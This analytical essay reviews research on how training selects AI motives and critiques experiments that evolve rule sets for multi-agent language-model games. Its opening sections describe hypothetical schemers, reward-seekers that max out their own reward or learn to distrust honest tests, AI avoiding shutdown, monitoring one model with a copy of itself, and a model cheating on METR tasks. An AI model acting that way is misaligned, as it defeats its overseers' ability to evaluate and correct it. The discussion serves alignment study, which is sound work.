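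When motives score equally, the outcome depends on how likely each one was before selection. Suppose motive A starts out ten times as likely as motive B. Selection multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so A is still ten times as likely. Mallen uses "implicit priors" to mean everything, apart from the score, that makes one motive more likely than another. He discusses two of them in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*.

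Simplicity is one factor that favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because a single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a habit that helps only in some. This advantage may be small, though, because an AI that wants a high score still has to learn all the skills needed to get one, such as how to fix a bug.

The other is that a model may lose reasoning it doesn't use. A schemer has to remember that it seeks selection only to serve a later goal, and that it should stop if selection no longer helps. Training never requires this extra step, so the model may lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

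Priors can also favour better motives. Developers first train language models on human writing, so the models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motives, and that natural selection had no comparable starting point. Developers can also reduce the advantage of bad motives through inoculation prompting, which means telling the AI during training that exploiting the test is allowed. A well-meaning AI then exploits the test too, and scores about as well as one with bad motives.

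An earlier mathematical result has the same structure. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. It proves that such an agent is likely to avoid being shut down in a new situation where it can. This result also depends on which of those goals training tends to produce.

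### What happens when developers select against visible faults

Redwood Research uses the theory to predict which motives developers would notice. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its training process inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about reward in the current training episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers won't release it afterwards. An influence-seeker is a fitness-seeker that wants above all to keep its influence over the AI's behaviour, so it should refuse the offer and behave well.

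If the developers then train against whatever the test reveals, they may remove the reward-seeking, or they may teach the AI not to believe that the test is honest. They may also end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer. Selection against visible faults can thus create new unseen ones, whereas in the screening example the number of unseen cases stayed at ten. Mallen thinks developers could avoid this fairly easily if they weren't racing one another. As it is, they may have to choose between releasing a visibly misaligned AI (one with aims they didn't intend), training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind.

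More encouragingly, if developers use a reward-seeker to monitor a copy of itself, it will probably report misbehaviour, because it gains nothing from protecting the copy. That would hold only while developers can recognise misbehaviour well enough to reward the report.

The evidence for this is still thin. Mallen writes in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that misalignment in current systems is somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. He calls his analysis of the dangers "inherently speculative". GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks fits the theory, but a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all have cheated on them.

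### Objections to the theory

The most serious objection is that selection in training may not be the main source of an AI's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the original theory left out an AI's reflection on its own goals, which might be the dominant influence. It also notes that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection among our ancestors. AI systems that share memories, communicate with other copies and keep learning could likewise change their motives after training ends.

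The theory also assumes that training finds motives close to the highest-scoring ones. Redwood Research acknowledges that nobody knows how close real training comes. If an early habit already scores well, training may never reach the motive that would score slightly better. The order in which an AI learns things would then matter more than how the motives rank by score.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This counts against treating deployed models like animals struggling to survive, but the behavioural selection model is mainly about training, which does strengthen some patterns and weaken others.

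The theory is also hard to test, because the rival motives produce the same behaviour in training. *From personas to intentions* warns that training can improve an AI's results on safety tests without changing its underlying motives, and calls for evidence that can tell competing explanations apart. A test that makes the AI an honest offer could in principle provide such evidence, but the AI has little reason to believe the offer, since developers could interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train against the misbehaviour. A reward-seeker that expects this may behave as well as an AI with no interest in reward.

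## Can evolutionary search write rules that govern a group of agents?

Rules that suit a single agent may not suit a group. An agent told to be helpful and honest can serve one user well, but six such agents may send each other so many messages that little work gets done. This is hard to predict by reading the rules. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) therefore evolved a constitution by testing each version on six language-model agents in a simple game.

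### The game

The game takes place on a 6 × 6 grid and lasts 40 turns. Three agents form the Shelter team, which needs 150 units of wood for its project, and the other three form the Market team, which needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems. An agent sees only its own square and the squares around it. Each turn it takes one action, such as moving, gathering a resource, depositing it in a project or sending a message. It can also try to steal from another agent, which works 40% of the time, or attack one, which eliminates the target 25% of the time.

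Every ten turns, a part of the program called the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least. It does this four times, the last time on the final turn, so at most two of the six agents survive. This gives agents a reason to harm each other, because an agent can escape removal by depositing more or by making a rival deposit less.

All the agents run on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. In each game, every agent has the same constitution in its prompt.

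### The score and the search

The Stability Score is the fitness function:

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

*P* is productivity, the average completion of the two projects. *V* is the share of the six agents still alive at the end. *C* is conflict, the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. Since the Overseer always removes four agents, *V* can't exceed one third, and the highest possible score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6.

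The search started from an adversarial constitution, which told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first. It ran for 30 iterations on three islands of ten constitutions each, with a MAP-Elites grid to keep them varied. To make each new candidate, GPT-OSS-120B revised an existing constitution using its score, productivity and conflict rate. The program ran two games under the new rules and averaged the scores. A full search took about 180 games and cost $50 to $100.

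### What the search found

Kumar and colleagues compared the best evolved constitution with three others. One was the adversarial constitution. Another told agents to be "helpful, harmless and honest", a slogan from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the third in a single attempt, from a description of the game. These are the averages over ten games each:

| Constitution | Stability Score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Social actions |
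|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

Agents with the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules spent most of their turns on social actions, which are messages and gifts. In one game, an agent carrying wood used a turn to announce where it had found the wood and that it was on its way to deposit it. In a whole game under the evolved rules, the agents sent only three messages, all about the same pile of stone.

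The evolved constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

| Priority | Rule | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deposit First | Deposit any resource the team needs at once, before moving or gathering |
| 2 | Survival Focus | Keep its deposits above those of the lowest teammate |
| 3 | Gather & Deposit | When carrying nothing useful, gather any needed resource on its square |
| 4 | Dynamic Targeting | Move towards the resource the team lacks most, and avoid squares a teammate is heading for |
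| 5 | Share Resources | Give any surplus to nearby teammates |
| 6 | Report Rich Cluster | Send a message to everyone only on a square with two or more needed resources |
| 7 | Conflict Avoidance | Never attack or steal, unless another agent has attacked it that turn |

Most of these rules are tactics for this particular game. Only Rule 7 is about harming others. It comes last, and its stated reason is "Minimizing conflict protects score". The "helpful, harmless, honest" rules forbid harm outright, and the agents that followed them didn't attack anyone either. The evolved rules therefore got the agents to do more work but didn't make them more peaceful.

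Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative norms can be "discovered rather than prescribed". The search did find the rules, but the agents received them already written. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) reserves the term "social norms" for unwritten expectations that guide how people behave in a group, and contrasts them with explicit rules. By that definition, the rules from the experiment are good instructions but not social norms.

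### What produced the gain

Survival adds 0.1 to the score of every constitution except the adversarial one. Kumar and colleagues describe this term as protection for the worst-off agents, but no constitution can save more than two of the six. Neither the evolved rules nor the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules led to any conflict. The 0.307 difference between their scores therefore comes entirely from productivity.

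Kumar and colleagues credit much of the higher productivity to agents communicating less. When all agents follow the same ranked rules, each can predict what its teammates will do, so they don't need to discuss it. The record of the winning search only partly supports this explanation, because most of the improvement came while the agents were still spending a quarter of their turns on social actions. Between iterations 11 and 18, the productivity of the best constitution rose from 31% to 83%, while social actions fell only from 33% to 25%. The agents nearly stopped communicating at iteration 23, when the Deposit First rule also appeared, and productivity then rose to 95%.

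The other constitutions were also weak competition. "Be helpful" isn't a serious strategy for gathering wood, and it isn't surprising that agents shared information under the honesty rule and Claude's rules, since both told them to. According to the paper, Claude knew the objective when it wrote its rules, but the prompt in the appendix omits the scoring formula and states that the game has no explicit winner. The prompt also states that agents can carry only one resource at a time, although the game sets no limit.

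The model that revised the evolved rules had more help. Each time, its prompt included questions about whether the rules were specific enough, whether their order was right, and whether agents were wasting turns. The winning constitution is specific and strictly ordered, and it wastes few turns. Evolution may well have been needed to find the details, but the researchers had already pointed the search towards these qualities. In a fairer comparison, Claude or a human expert would get the same formula and the same questions, and could revise the rules over 180 games.

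The evolved constitution also came from the best of five searches. Three searches with a single island ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and two with three islands ended at 0.530 and 0.577. The worst of the five did no better than the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules, so running only one search may give a poor result.

Kumar and colleagues tested the rules only in the game where they had evolved, with the same model playing every agent. They list transfer to other environments as future work, and *Internal vs. External* (2026) has since found that evolved rules can do harm when incentives change. Two of the ten final games also came from the search, which had picked this constitution because it did well in them. This probably matters little, because if those two games averaged 0.577, the other eight averaged about 0.551. But Kumar and colleagues also report a highest score of 0.570 across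 the ten games, which is impossible if the ten include two that averaged 0.577.

A larger problem is that the productivity figures don't fit the paper's description of the simulation. With the Overseer removing one agent every ten turns, the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns between them. At the paper's stated rate of one unit per turn, they could gather at most 180 of the 300 units that the projects need, yet the reported productivity of 91% implies about 273. The program may let agents pick up several units at once. All four constitutions presumably ran in the same program, so their ranking could still be right, but the percentages are hard to interpret until someone checks the code, which Kumar and colleagues promise to release.

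### What the weights permit

Suppose a constitution has a productivity of 0.5, two survivors and no conflict. Its score is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. A revised version raises productivity to 0.8, but the agents now commit five attacks or thefts per game, so *C* is 0.5. Its score is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.40. The search would select the more violent version, because the 0.3 rise in *P* adds 0.15 to the score and the 0.5 rise in *C* subtracts only 0.10.

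Each attack or theft lowers the score by 0.02 points, as much as losing four percentage points of productivity, or about 12 units of wood or stone. If an attack eliminates an agent that would otherwise have survived to the end, the score falls by another 0.05. Because *C* stops rising after ten attacks and thefts, any further ones lower the score only if they reduce survival or output.

The evolved agents were peaceful because violence was a poor strategy in this game. Three in four attacks fail, and an agent that attacks loses a turn it could have used to gather resources. If attacks succeeded more often, or if stealing were faster than gathering, the same score could have led the search to aggressive rules.

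Kumar and colleagues also scored their finished constitutions with 27 other combinations of weights. Each time, the evolved rules beat the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules, which beat the adversarial ones. But the ranking could not have come out differently. The evolved rules and the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules have the same survival rate and no conflict, so the evolved rules, which are more productive, win under any positive weight for productivity. The adversarial rules are worst on all three measures, so they always come last.

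Repeating the whole search with different weights, to see which rules it produces, would be more informative. Suppose the weights in the example above were 0.4 for productivity and 0.3 for conflict, both within the range that Kumar and colleagues tried. The extra output would then add 0.12 to the score and the extra conflict would subtract 0.15, so the search would keep the peaceful version instead.

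A designer could also set a limit instead of a weight, and discard any constitution under which agents attack each other more than a fixed number of times. No amount of wood could then make up for exceeding the limit. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and reducing violence further below it would not improve a constitution's score.

### Earlier searches for rules

In the 1990s, long before language models, researchers designed rules called "social laws" that let teams of robots work without getting in each other's way. Finding the best rules is often difficult. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) proves that deriving rules from records of agents' behaviour is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Evolutionary search can't guarantee the best answer, but it can often find a good one.

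*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) used evolutionary search to set the tax rules for a simulated society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade their taxes. The rules were numbers: a tax rate and a share of the common fund for each of five wealth groups, the chance of catching an evader, and the size of the fine. The search kept a population of 100 sets of numbers and combined the better ones. It scored each set on 500 simulated runs, whereas the constitution experiment used two games per candidate.

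Montes and Sierra scored the rules on two values, each on a scale from −1 to 1. They measured equality by how evenly wealth was spread at the end, and fairness by the share of evaders who ended up in the poorest fifth. They then ran the search with four different goals:

| Goal of the search | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness alone | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
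| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When the search optimised equality alone, wealth ended up almost even, but most of the evaders were the richest members of society. The score didn't account for evasion, so the search didn't select against this. Optimising fairness alone pushed evaders to the bottom of the wealth distribution, but also made many honest taxpayers poorer.

The scoring methods in the last two rows both give weight to each value, but they lead to different rules. When the search scored rules by the product of the two values, it accepted slightly less equality in return for much more fairness. It couldn't make that trade when the score was the lower of the two values, because a gain in the higher value can't make up for a loss in the lower one. The choice between these methods is a moral one, and Montes and Sierra leave it to the system's designer, who also decides what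 "equality" and "fairness" mean in the simulation.

They also measured how much each rule contributed to the score, using a method from game theory called the Shapley value. It removes a rule from every possible combination of the rules and takes a weighted average of the changes in the score. The rules for equality scored 0.61 above a society without taxes. Of that, the tax rates accounted for 0.50 and catching and fining evaders for 0.08.

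Nobody has published such an analysis of the evolved constitution, so it isn't clear which of its seven rules matter. Testing all 128 combinations of the rules in ten games each would take 1,280 games and cost about $350 to $700 at the prices that Kumar and colleagues report. If Deposit First accounts for most of the gain, a person could have just added that sentence to the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules.

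### Who should choose the weights?

The problem of weights also arose in earlier work on designing rules automatically. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) describes a program that selects regulations using a weighted sum of their coverage, cost and support for moral values. The program can find the best selection for given weights, but it can't determine how much a moral value is worth in money.

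Searching without fixed weights is one way to put off the decision. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) used evolutionary algorithms with several separate objectives to find rules that serve different values and different groups of agents at once. Such algorithms can return a range of compromises, none of which is better than another on every value. People can then see what they would give up with each option before choosing one.

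Another approach is to ask the people who live under the rules. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) did this with an investment game for groups of four. In each round, players decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%. One player always received ten coins, and in most games the other three received fewer. The researchers trained an AI system to divide the fund in whatever way would win the most votes. They used reinforcement learning, not evolution, but both methods require the designer to choose what to reward.

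Training the system on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against a rule that split the payout equally, and 60.8% against one that paid players in proportion to what they put in. It won 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid players according to the share of their own coins that they contributed. When the gap between rich and poor players was widest, the AI's rule won only 47.4% against that rival, which was not reliably different from a tie.

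The AI's rule also rewarded the share that players contributed, but it paid almost nothing to those who gave less than about half of their coins. In a separate test, 63.3% of players preferred the AI's rule to the decisions of human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote. When the researchers replaced the imitation players with perfectly self-interested ones, the resulting rule favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the rich player stopped contributing, and everyone lost. Among players, 57.2% preferred the original rule. The results of a search that uses simulated people therefore depend heavily on how realistic those people are.

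Voting spares researchers from defining a good outcome themselves. They still have to decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design*. A simple majority can also harm a minority, so Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections to the score, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments.

The agents could also choose the rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose rules in plain language and vote on which to adopt. Whether they settle on rules that benefit the group depends partly on the model's built-in tendencies and the wording of the prompts. Whoever built the model and wrote the prompts therefore has much of the influence over the vote, while the people affected by the agents still have no say.

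The choice of weights in the constitution experiment affected only simulated agents, but it would matter much more for agents that run a warehouse or trade in a market. The company that deploys them gains from higher productivity, while other people may suffer much of the harm from conflict. If the company sets the weights alone, it has a reason to make the penalty for conflict too low. The people at risk have a strong claim to decide, before the search begins, which harms to prohibit. Koster and colleagues made votes the goal of their method, but they still see it as a way to design policies and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt them.

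## Do evolved rules hold when incentives change or opponents adapt?

A search fits its rules to the game it runs in, and the constitution experiment tested its rules only in that game. Two papers from May 2026, with some researchers in common, changed the conditions. One altered the payoffs after the search had finished. The other split the agents into two sides and evolved each side's rules against the other's. Both used six agents per game, all running GPT-OSS-120B, so neither shows how such rules would work with other models or in larger groups.

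### The public goods game

Both papers use the public goods game, which economists designed to study cooperation. In the version in *Internal vs. External*, six players receive 10 tokens each round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool and splits it equally among the players, whatever each gave. At a multiplier of 1.5, if everyone gives 10 tokens, the pool of 60 becomes 90 and each player gets back 15. If one player gives nothing and the others still give 10, each player gets back 12.5, and the free-rider ends up with 22.5 because they also kept their 10 tokens.

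At a multiplier of 1.5, each token in the pool earns the group a net half token but returns only 0.25 to the player who gave it. At 0.75, if all six players give 10 tokens, each gets back only 7.5. The group loses a quarter of every token contributed, and the giver gets back 0.125. A selfish player therefore gives nothing at either multiplier, but the group gains from contributions only when the multiplier is above 1.

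Players can also punish each other. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target. The game lasts 40 rounds, and every ten rounds the Overseer removes the poorest player, so two of the six survive.

### Evolved rules against rules that agents vote for

The researchers compared three conditions over 180 games. In the first, agents had no constitution. In the second, they began with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which the group passed or rejected by majority vote. The researchers call this deliberation, although they had switched off the debate stage. In the third, agents followed a fixed constitution that a search had evolved beforehand.

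Besides the public goods game, the agents played a longer version of the grid game from the constitution experiment and a trading game, in which they swapped goods to collect what each privately needed. The table gives the average Stability Score, which rewards productivity and survival and subtracts for conflict, over ten games per condition:

| Game | No rules | Rules agents voted for | Evolved rules |
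|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules were clearly best in the grid game and in the public goods game at 1.5. In the grid game, chance could explain the gap between the agents' own rules and no rules.

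In trading, none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers argue that a good trade depends on what each trader privately needs, so no general rule helps much. The evolved trading rules were indeed vague, advising traders, for example, to "consider rejecting" an offer. But scores varied so much between games that ten games per condition could easily have been too few to detect a small benefit.

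The comparison also favoured evolution in two ways. The model that revised the evolved rules was given the exact scoring formula, while the prompt for proposing amendments covered only whether rules were helping and why agents were being eliminated. The researchers also report only one evolved constitution for each game, and according to the appendix they chose it for its score in the same ten test games. Repeated searches in the constitution experiment ended with very different scores, so one good constitution is weak evidence of what the next search would find.

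### Why the ranking reversed

The main evolved rule for the public goods game is to contribute 10 tokens every round. The researchers evolved it at a multiplier of 1.5, then used it unchanged at 1.0 and 0.75. There it went from best to worst, because its score hardly moved while the other two scores rose sharply. According to the paper, contributing nothing became the rational choice, and deliberating agents could adapt their rules to this while a fixed constitution could not.

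Much of the pattern comes from how the paper measures productivity. The main text calls it "pool utilization", but the appendix defines it as the players' average wealth divided by what they would have if everyone contributed everything. That benchmark is 15 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5 and 7.5 at 0.75. Agents who contribute everything earn half as much at the lower multiplier, but the benchmark also halves, so their score stays the same. Agents who keep everything earn 10 tokens a round at any multiplier, so their score rises as the benchmark falls. Without changing their behaviour, they would score 0.35 at 1.5, 0.475 at 1.0 and 0.6 at 0.75.

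Full contribution scores 0.475 at every multiplier, below the maximum of 0.6, apparently because three of the six players leave early with only part of the wealth they could have earned. The evolved rules score between 0.470 and 0.477 throughout.

Converting the scores back into tokens removes the effect of the moving benchmark. These are the average amounts per player at the end of the game, from the 90 games that varied the multiplier:

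| Multiplier | No rules | Rules agents voted for | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 284 | 338 | 444 |
| 1.0 | 261 | 292 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 251 | 263 | 226 |

The reversal is real, since the agents with evolved rules ended up poorest at 0.75. They also lost about half their wealth between the first row and the last, even though their score stayed flat.

It is much less clear whether the deliberating agents adapted. At a multiplier of 1.0, contributions don't change the group's total wealth, because every token put into the pool is paid back out. Only punishment can reduce the total, since each token spent on it is lost and destroys three others. Agents without rules ended with 13% less than they would have had without any punishment, and deliberating agents with about 2.5% less. The paper's captions report zero conflict in all these games, but the scores contain small deductions that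 match this amount of punishment.

The paper doesn't report how much agents contributed at the other multipliers, but the same deductions let us estimate it. By these estimates, deliberating agents hardly responded to the change in multiplier, giving about 3.5 of their 10 tokens at both 1.5 and 0.75. Agents with no rules gave about 1.4 tokens at 1.5 and almost nothing at 0.75. The deliberating agents beat them at 0.75 because they punished each other less, even though they put more tokens into a pool that was losing value.

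This fits what Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found with a different family of models, Qwen 2.5. Human contributions in a public goods game fall over the rounds as players learn what others do, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models cooperated more when told that the game had no fixed end, yet they didn't stop contributing in a round they knew to be the last. Teo concludes that they respond to the general type of game and don't work out the best move for the specific game they are playing. It is also uncertain how clearly the agents in *Internal vs. External* learned that the multiplier had changed. The paper says they could see the multiplier, but the prompt in its appendix gives it as 1.5, with no placeholder for another value.

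A simpler explanation for the evolved rule's failure is that it calls for contributing but omits the condition that makes contributing worthwhile. When the search uses only a multiplier of 1.5, adding "if the multiplier is above 1" never raises a rule's score. Varying the multiplier during the search would reward rules that include the condition. The appendix describes a version that scores each candidate in all three games, but the paper reports no results for it.

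### Did punishment make the evolved rules work?

The evolved constitution also tells agents to spend one token punishing any player who gave less than 10 in the previous round. None of the 30 deliberation runs produced such a rule. The researchers call this the punishment gap and think it explains much of the difference in scores, since experiments with people have shown that costly punishment can sustain cooperation. They think groups that govern themselves are reluctant to adopt sanctions against their own members.

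The agents adopted penalties in 29 of the 30 runs, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little. But no part of the program enforced these penalties, so they had no effect unless agents chose to comply. The agents never adopted a rule requiring one agent to pay to punish another. Ten of the 30 runs were trading games, which have no punishment action. The public goods game has one, but the prompt for proposing amendments doesn't mention it, whereas the prompt for the evolutionary search lists it and explains its cost.

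It is also doubtful that punishment raised the evolved score. At a multiplier of 1.0, the agents with evolved rules kept almost exactly the wealth they would have had without punishment. All six were told to contribute everything and nearly always did, so there was hardly anyone to punish. The threat of punishment might still have mattered, but the researchers didn't test this by removing the punishment rule and replaying the game.

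Other language models have cooperated with little punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that allowed neither. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the nine models tested punished between 0 and 0.88 times. Llama 3.3 70B almost always joined the group with rewards and punishments, punished about once for every 17 rewards, and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens, slightly more than people did. Several models built for step-by-step reasoning contributed far less. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

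The claim that no deliberating agent ever *proposed* punishment goes further than the evidence, because the paper's table covers only rules that the agents adopted. Agents may propose punishments that they don't adopt, as in Rehm's (2026) *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Groups of five agents shared a simulated fishery and wrote laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. Laws that would expel a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed. Someone who read only the adopted laws would have concluded that the agents hardly ever thought of expulsion.

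### Evolving rules against an opponent

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents, called Blue, a constitution with rules for contributing and punishing free-riders. The other three, called Red, had rules for free-riding, such as announcing high contributions and then giving little. The program revised Blue's rules against Red's latest version, then Red's against Blue's, for 30 generations.

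Red's score rose from 0.177 to 0.782 and Blue's from 0.370 to 0.777. The scores also converged at about 0.78 with multipliers of 1.2, 2.0 and 3.0. Kumar and colleagues describe this as an arms race that ended with the two sides even, as Blue learned that it had to punish and Red learned to contribute enough to avoid punishment.

The free-riders most likely became contributors because the scoring formula rewarded it. Each side's score uses the Stability Score's weights, but the penalty is for free-riding within that side instead of conflict. Nobody can die in this version, so both sides start with the full 0.3 for survival, and the highest possible score is 0.8. Both sides scored 0.78, which would be impossible if one could gain only at the other's expense. The formula also penalises Red for free-riding, so selection would favour Red rules that drop it even if Blue never punished anyone. All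 four multipliers were above 1, where contributing benefits the group, so the experiment did not test the conditions under which the evolved rules failed in *Internal vs. External*.

A second run supports this reading. The researchers changed Red's fitness to 1 minus Blue's score, so Red gained only by lowering Blue's score. Blue's score then stayed at about 0.20 for the rest of the run. The game was the same, and the outcome differed because of what the search rewarded and Red's starting rules.

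### Why separate scores produced no contest

Each side in the grid world gathers resources for its own projects, and there is no common pool. The researchers first scored each side only on its own performance. They kept Blue's rules fixed at the seven from the constitution experiment and started Red with instructions to sabotage, hoard and protect itself.

Red evolved into a second productive team. Its score rose from 0.483 to a peak of 0.602, while Blue's stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. The correlation between their scores over 30 generations was +0.088, where −1 would mean that one side always lost as the other gained and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Red's behavior therefore had almost no bearing on Blue.

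Suppose Red scores 0.50 and Blue 0.70, and a new Red rule makes Red's agents spend some of their turns attacking. Red gathers less and falls to 0.45, but Blue loses agents and falls to 0.55. A search based only on Red's score would reject the rule. If the search uses Red's score minus Blue's, it keeps the rule, because the difference improves from −0.20 to −0.10. Kumar and colleagues adopted the second method, which they call score-advantage fitness. It is an example of fitness coupling, the general idea that a contest needs a score in which each side's result depends on the other's.

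Anyone testing rules against an evolving attacker first has to check that the search gives the attacker a reason to attack. Under separate scoring, Red had no such reason, so Blue's rules would have appeared to withstand 30 generations of attack.

### Results in the grid world

With the difference as the score, the researchers ran several contests of 30 generations each. A positive figure means that Red was ahead:

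| Contest | Red's score minus Blue's |
|---|---|
| Only Red evolves | −0.27 on average |
| Only Red evolves, and attacks need an ally nearby to work well | −0.66 on average |
| Both evolve | −0.005 on average, +0.192 at the end |
| Both evolve, and both see everyone's actions | +0.267 at the end |
| Both evolve, and only Red sees everyone's actions | +0.415 at the end |

In the first contest, Red never took the lead. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the precision of Blue's rules, but they also report that a 20-line program eliminated every Blue agent by turn 8 by walking up to the nearest opponent and attacking it. Blue's rules therefore survived only because the search was poor at finding attacks, and Red was no closer to winning in generation 30 than in generation 1.

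The second contest kept the rules but changed how often attacks succeeded. A lone attacker succeeded 5% of the time instead of 25%, and an attacker with an ally beside the target succeeded 60% of the time. Red's average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66, which the researchers present as a way to defend Blue without changing its constitution. But in the generations for which the paper gives figures, the gap widened because Red did worse, and Blue was no better off. Blue's score averaged 0.64 without the change and 0.56 with it, while Red's fell from 0.37 to −0.07. Only attacks on one's own side can push a score below zero, so Red's agents were probably hitting each other, which is easy to do when no agent can see who belongs to which side.

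When both sides evolved, the contest was roughly even, but both did badly. Blue finished at 0.191, compared with 0.566 when only Red evolved. Red did best when it could see the actions of all six agents and Blue could see only its own three. Red led there in 25 of 30 generations, at one point by 0.503.

It makes sense that a side that can't see its opponent's moves has trouble evolving an answer to them, but each condition was run only once, and the lead swings widely within a run. With the information advantage, Red was behind by 0.038 in generation 10, then ahead by 0.503 in generation 20 and 0.111 in generation 25. The difference between +0.267 and +0.415 at the end could easily be chance. Some published scores also fall outside the range the formula allows, including one of −0.367 when the minimum is −0.2, so the program must calculate something differently from the description.

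### How noise misleads the search

In most of these contests, the search scored each constitution by its average over two games. Kumar and colleagues found that this could be too few. They rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score and started it with purely hostile rules. After five generations, Red's fitness reached 0.871, where 1 means Blue scored nothing. By generation 30 it had fallen to 0.508. Red's constitution had also grown from about six rules to nearly nine, many of them about gathering and building, which earned Red nothing. When the researchers averaged five games instead of two, Red stayed hostile for all 30 generations and finished at 0.825.

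Playing more games makes it less likely that the worse of two constitutions will score higher by chance. Suppose one constitution's true average score is 0.10 higher than the other's, and the score of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.15. The worse constitution will have the higher average about 25% of the time with two games each, and about 15% of the time with five.

The rules drifted towards productive work, whereas noise alone would have pushed them in random directions. This is probably because the language model that rewrites them tends to add helpful instructions whatever the score rewards, and noisy selection leaves in many additions that accurate selection would remove. In a run of 60 generations with two games per candidate, Red reached its most damaging point, 0.917, in generation 23 and then drifted back to 0.516, which fits this explanation. Only one run used five games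 per candidate, so it is too early to say that five are enough.

The same problem affects searches for cooperative rules. The search in *Internal vs. External* scored each candidate on a single game, and the search in the constitution experiment used two. Either search could have discarded good rules because of one unlucky game. Noise can also let broken candidates through. In two of the contests, constitutions with programming errors became parents, and all their descendants failed to load and scored zero. One search recovered after nine generations, and the other never did. The researchers have since added a check for such errors.

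### Are rules that evolved against opponents sturdier?

Kumar and colleagues explicitly don't claim that Blue rules evolved against Red hold up better against a new attacker than rules evolved without one. To find out, they would have to test both sets of rules against a new attacker, which they haven't done.

The nearest evidence comes from evolved programs rather than rules. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a separate project led by a different Kumar, evolved small programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. Each program evolved against a single opponent beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs. When the researchers made each new program face all the earlier winners, the winners became better over many rounds at beating human-written programs that the search had never used.

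If constitutions behave like Core War programs, facing many opponents may matter more than facing one. In the contests between Red and Blue, each side evolved only against the other's latest version, so it could have lost the ability to handle earlier ones. Saving every past Red constitution and scoring Blue against a sample of them would be a modest change. However, agents interpret their rules, whereas Core War programs run exactly as written. A Core War program also only has to win, while a constitution has to let its agents get their work done as well.

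### Evolving rules first and amending them later

*Internal vs. External* proposes evolving a constitution in advance, then letting the agents amend it as conditions change. In the public goods game, agents would start with the rule to contribute 10 tokens and could vote to repeal it if the multiplier fell below 1. Nobody has tested this. The idea is sensible if agents notice and respond to changes, but the estimated contributions at a multiplier of 0.75 suggest that these agents didn't.

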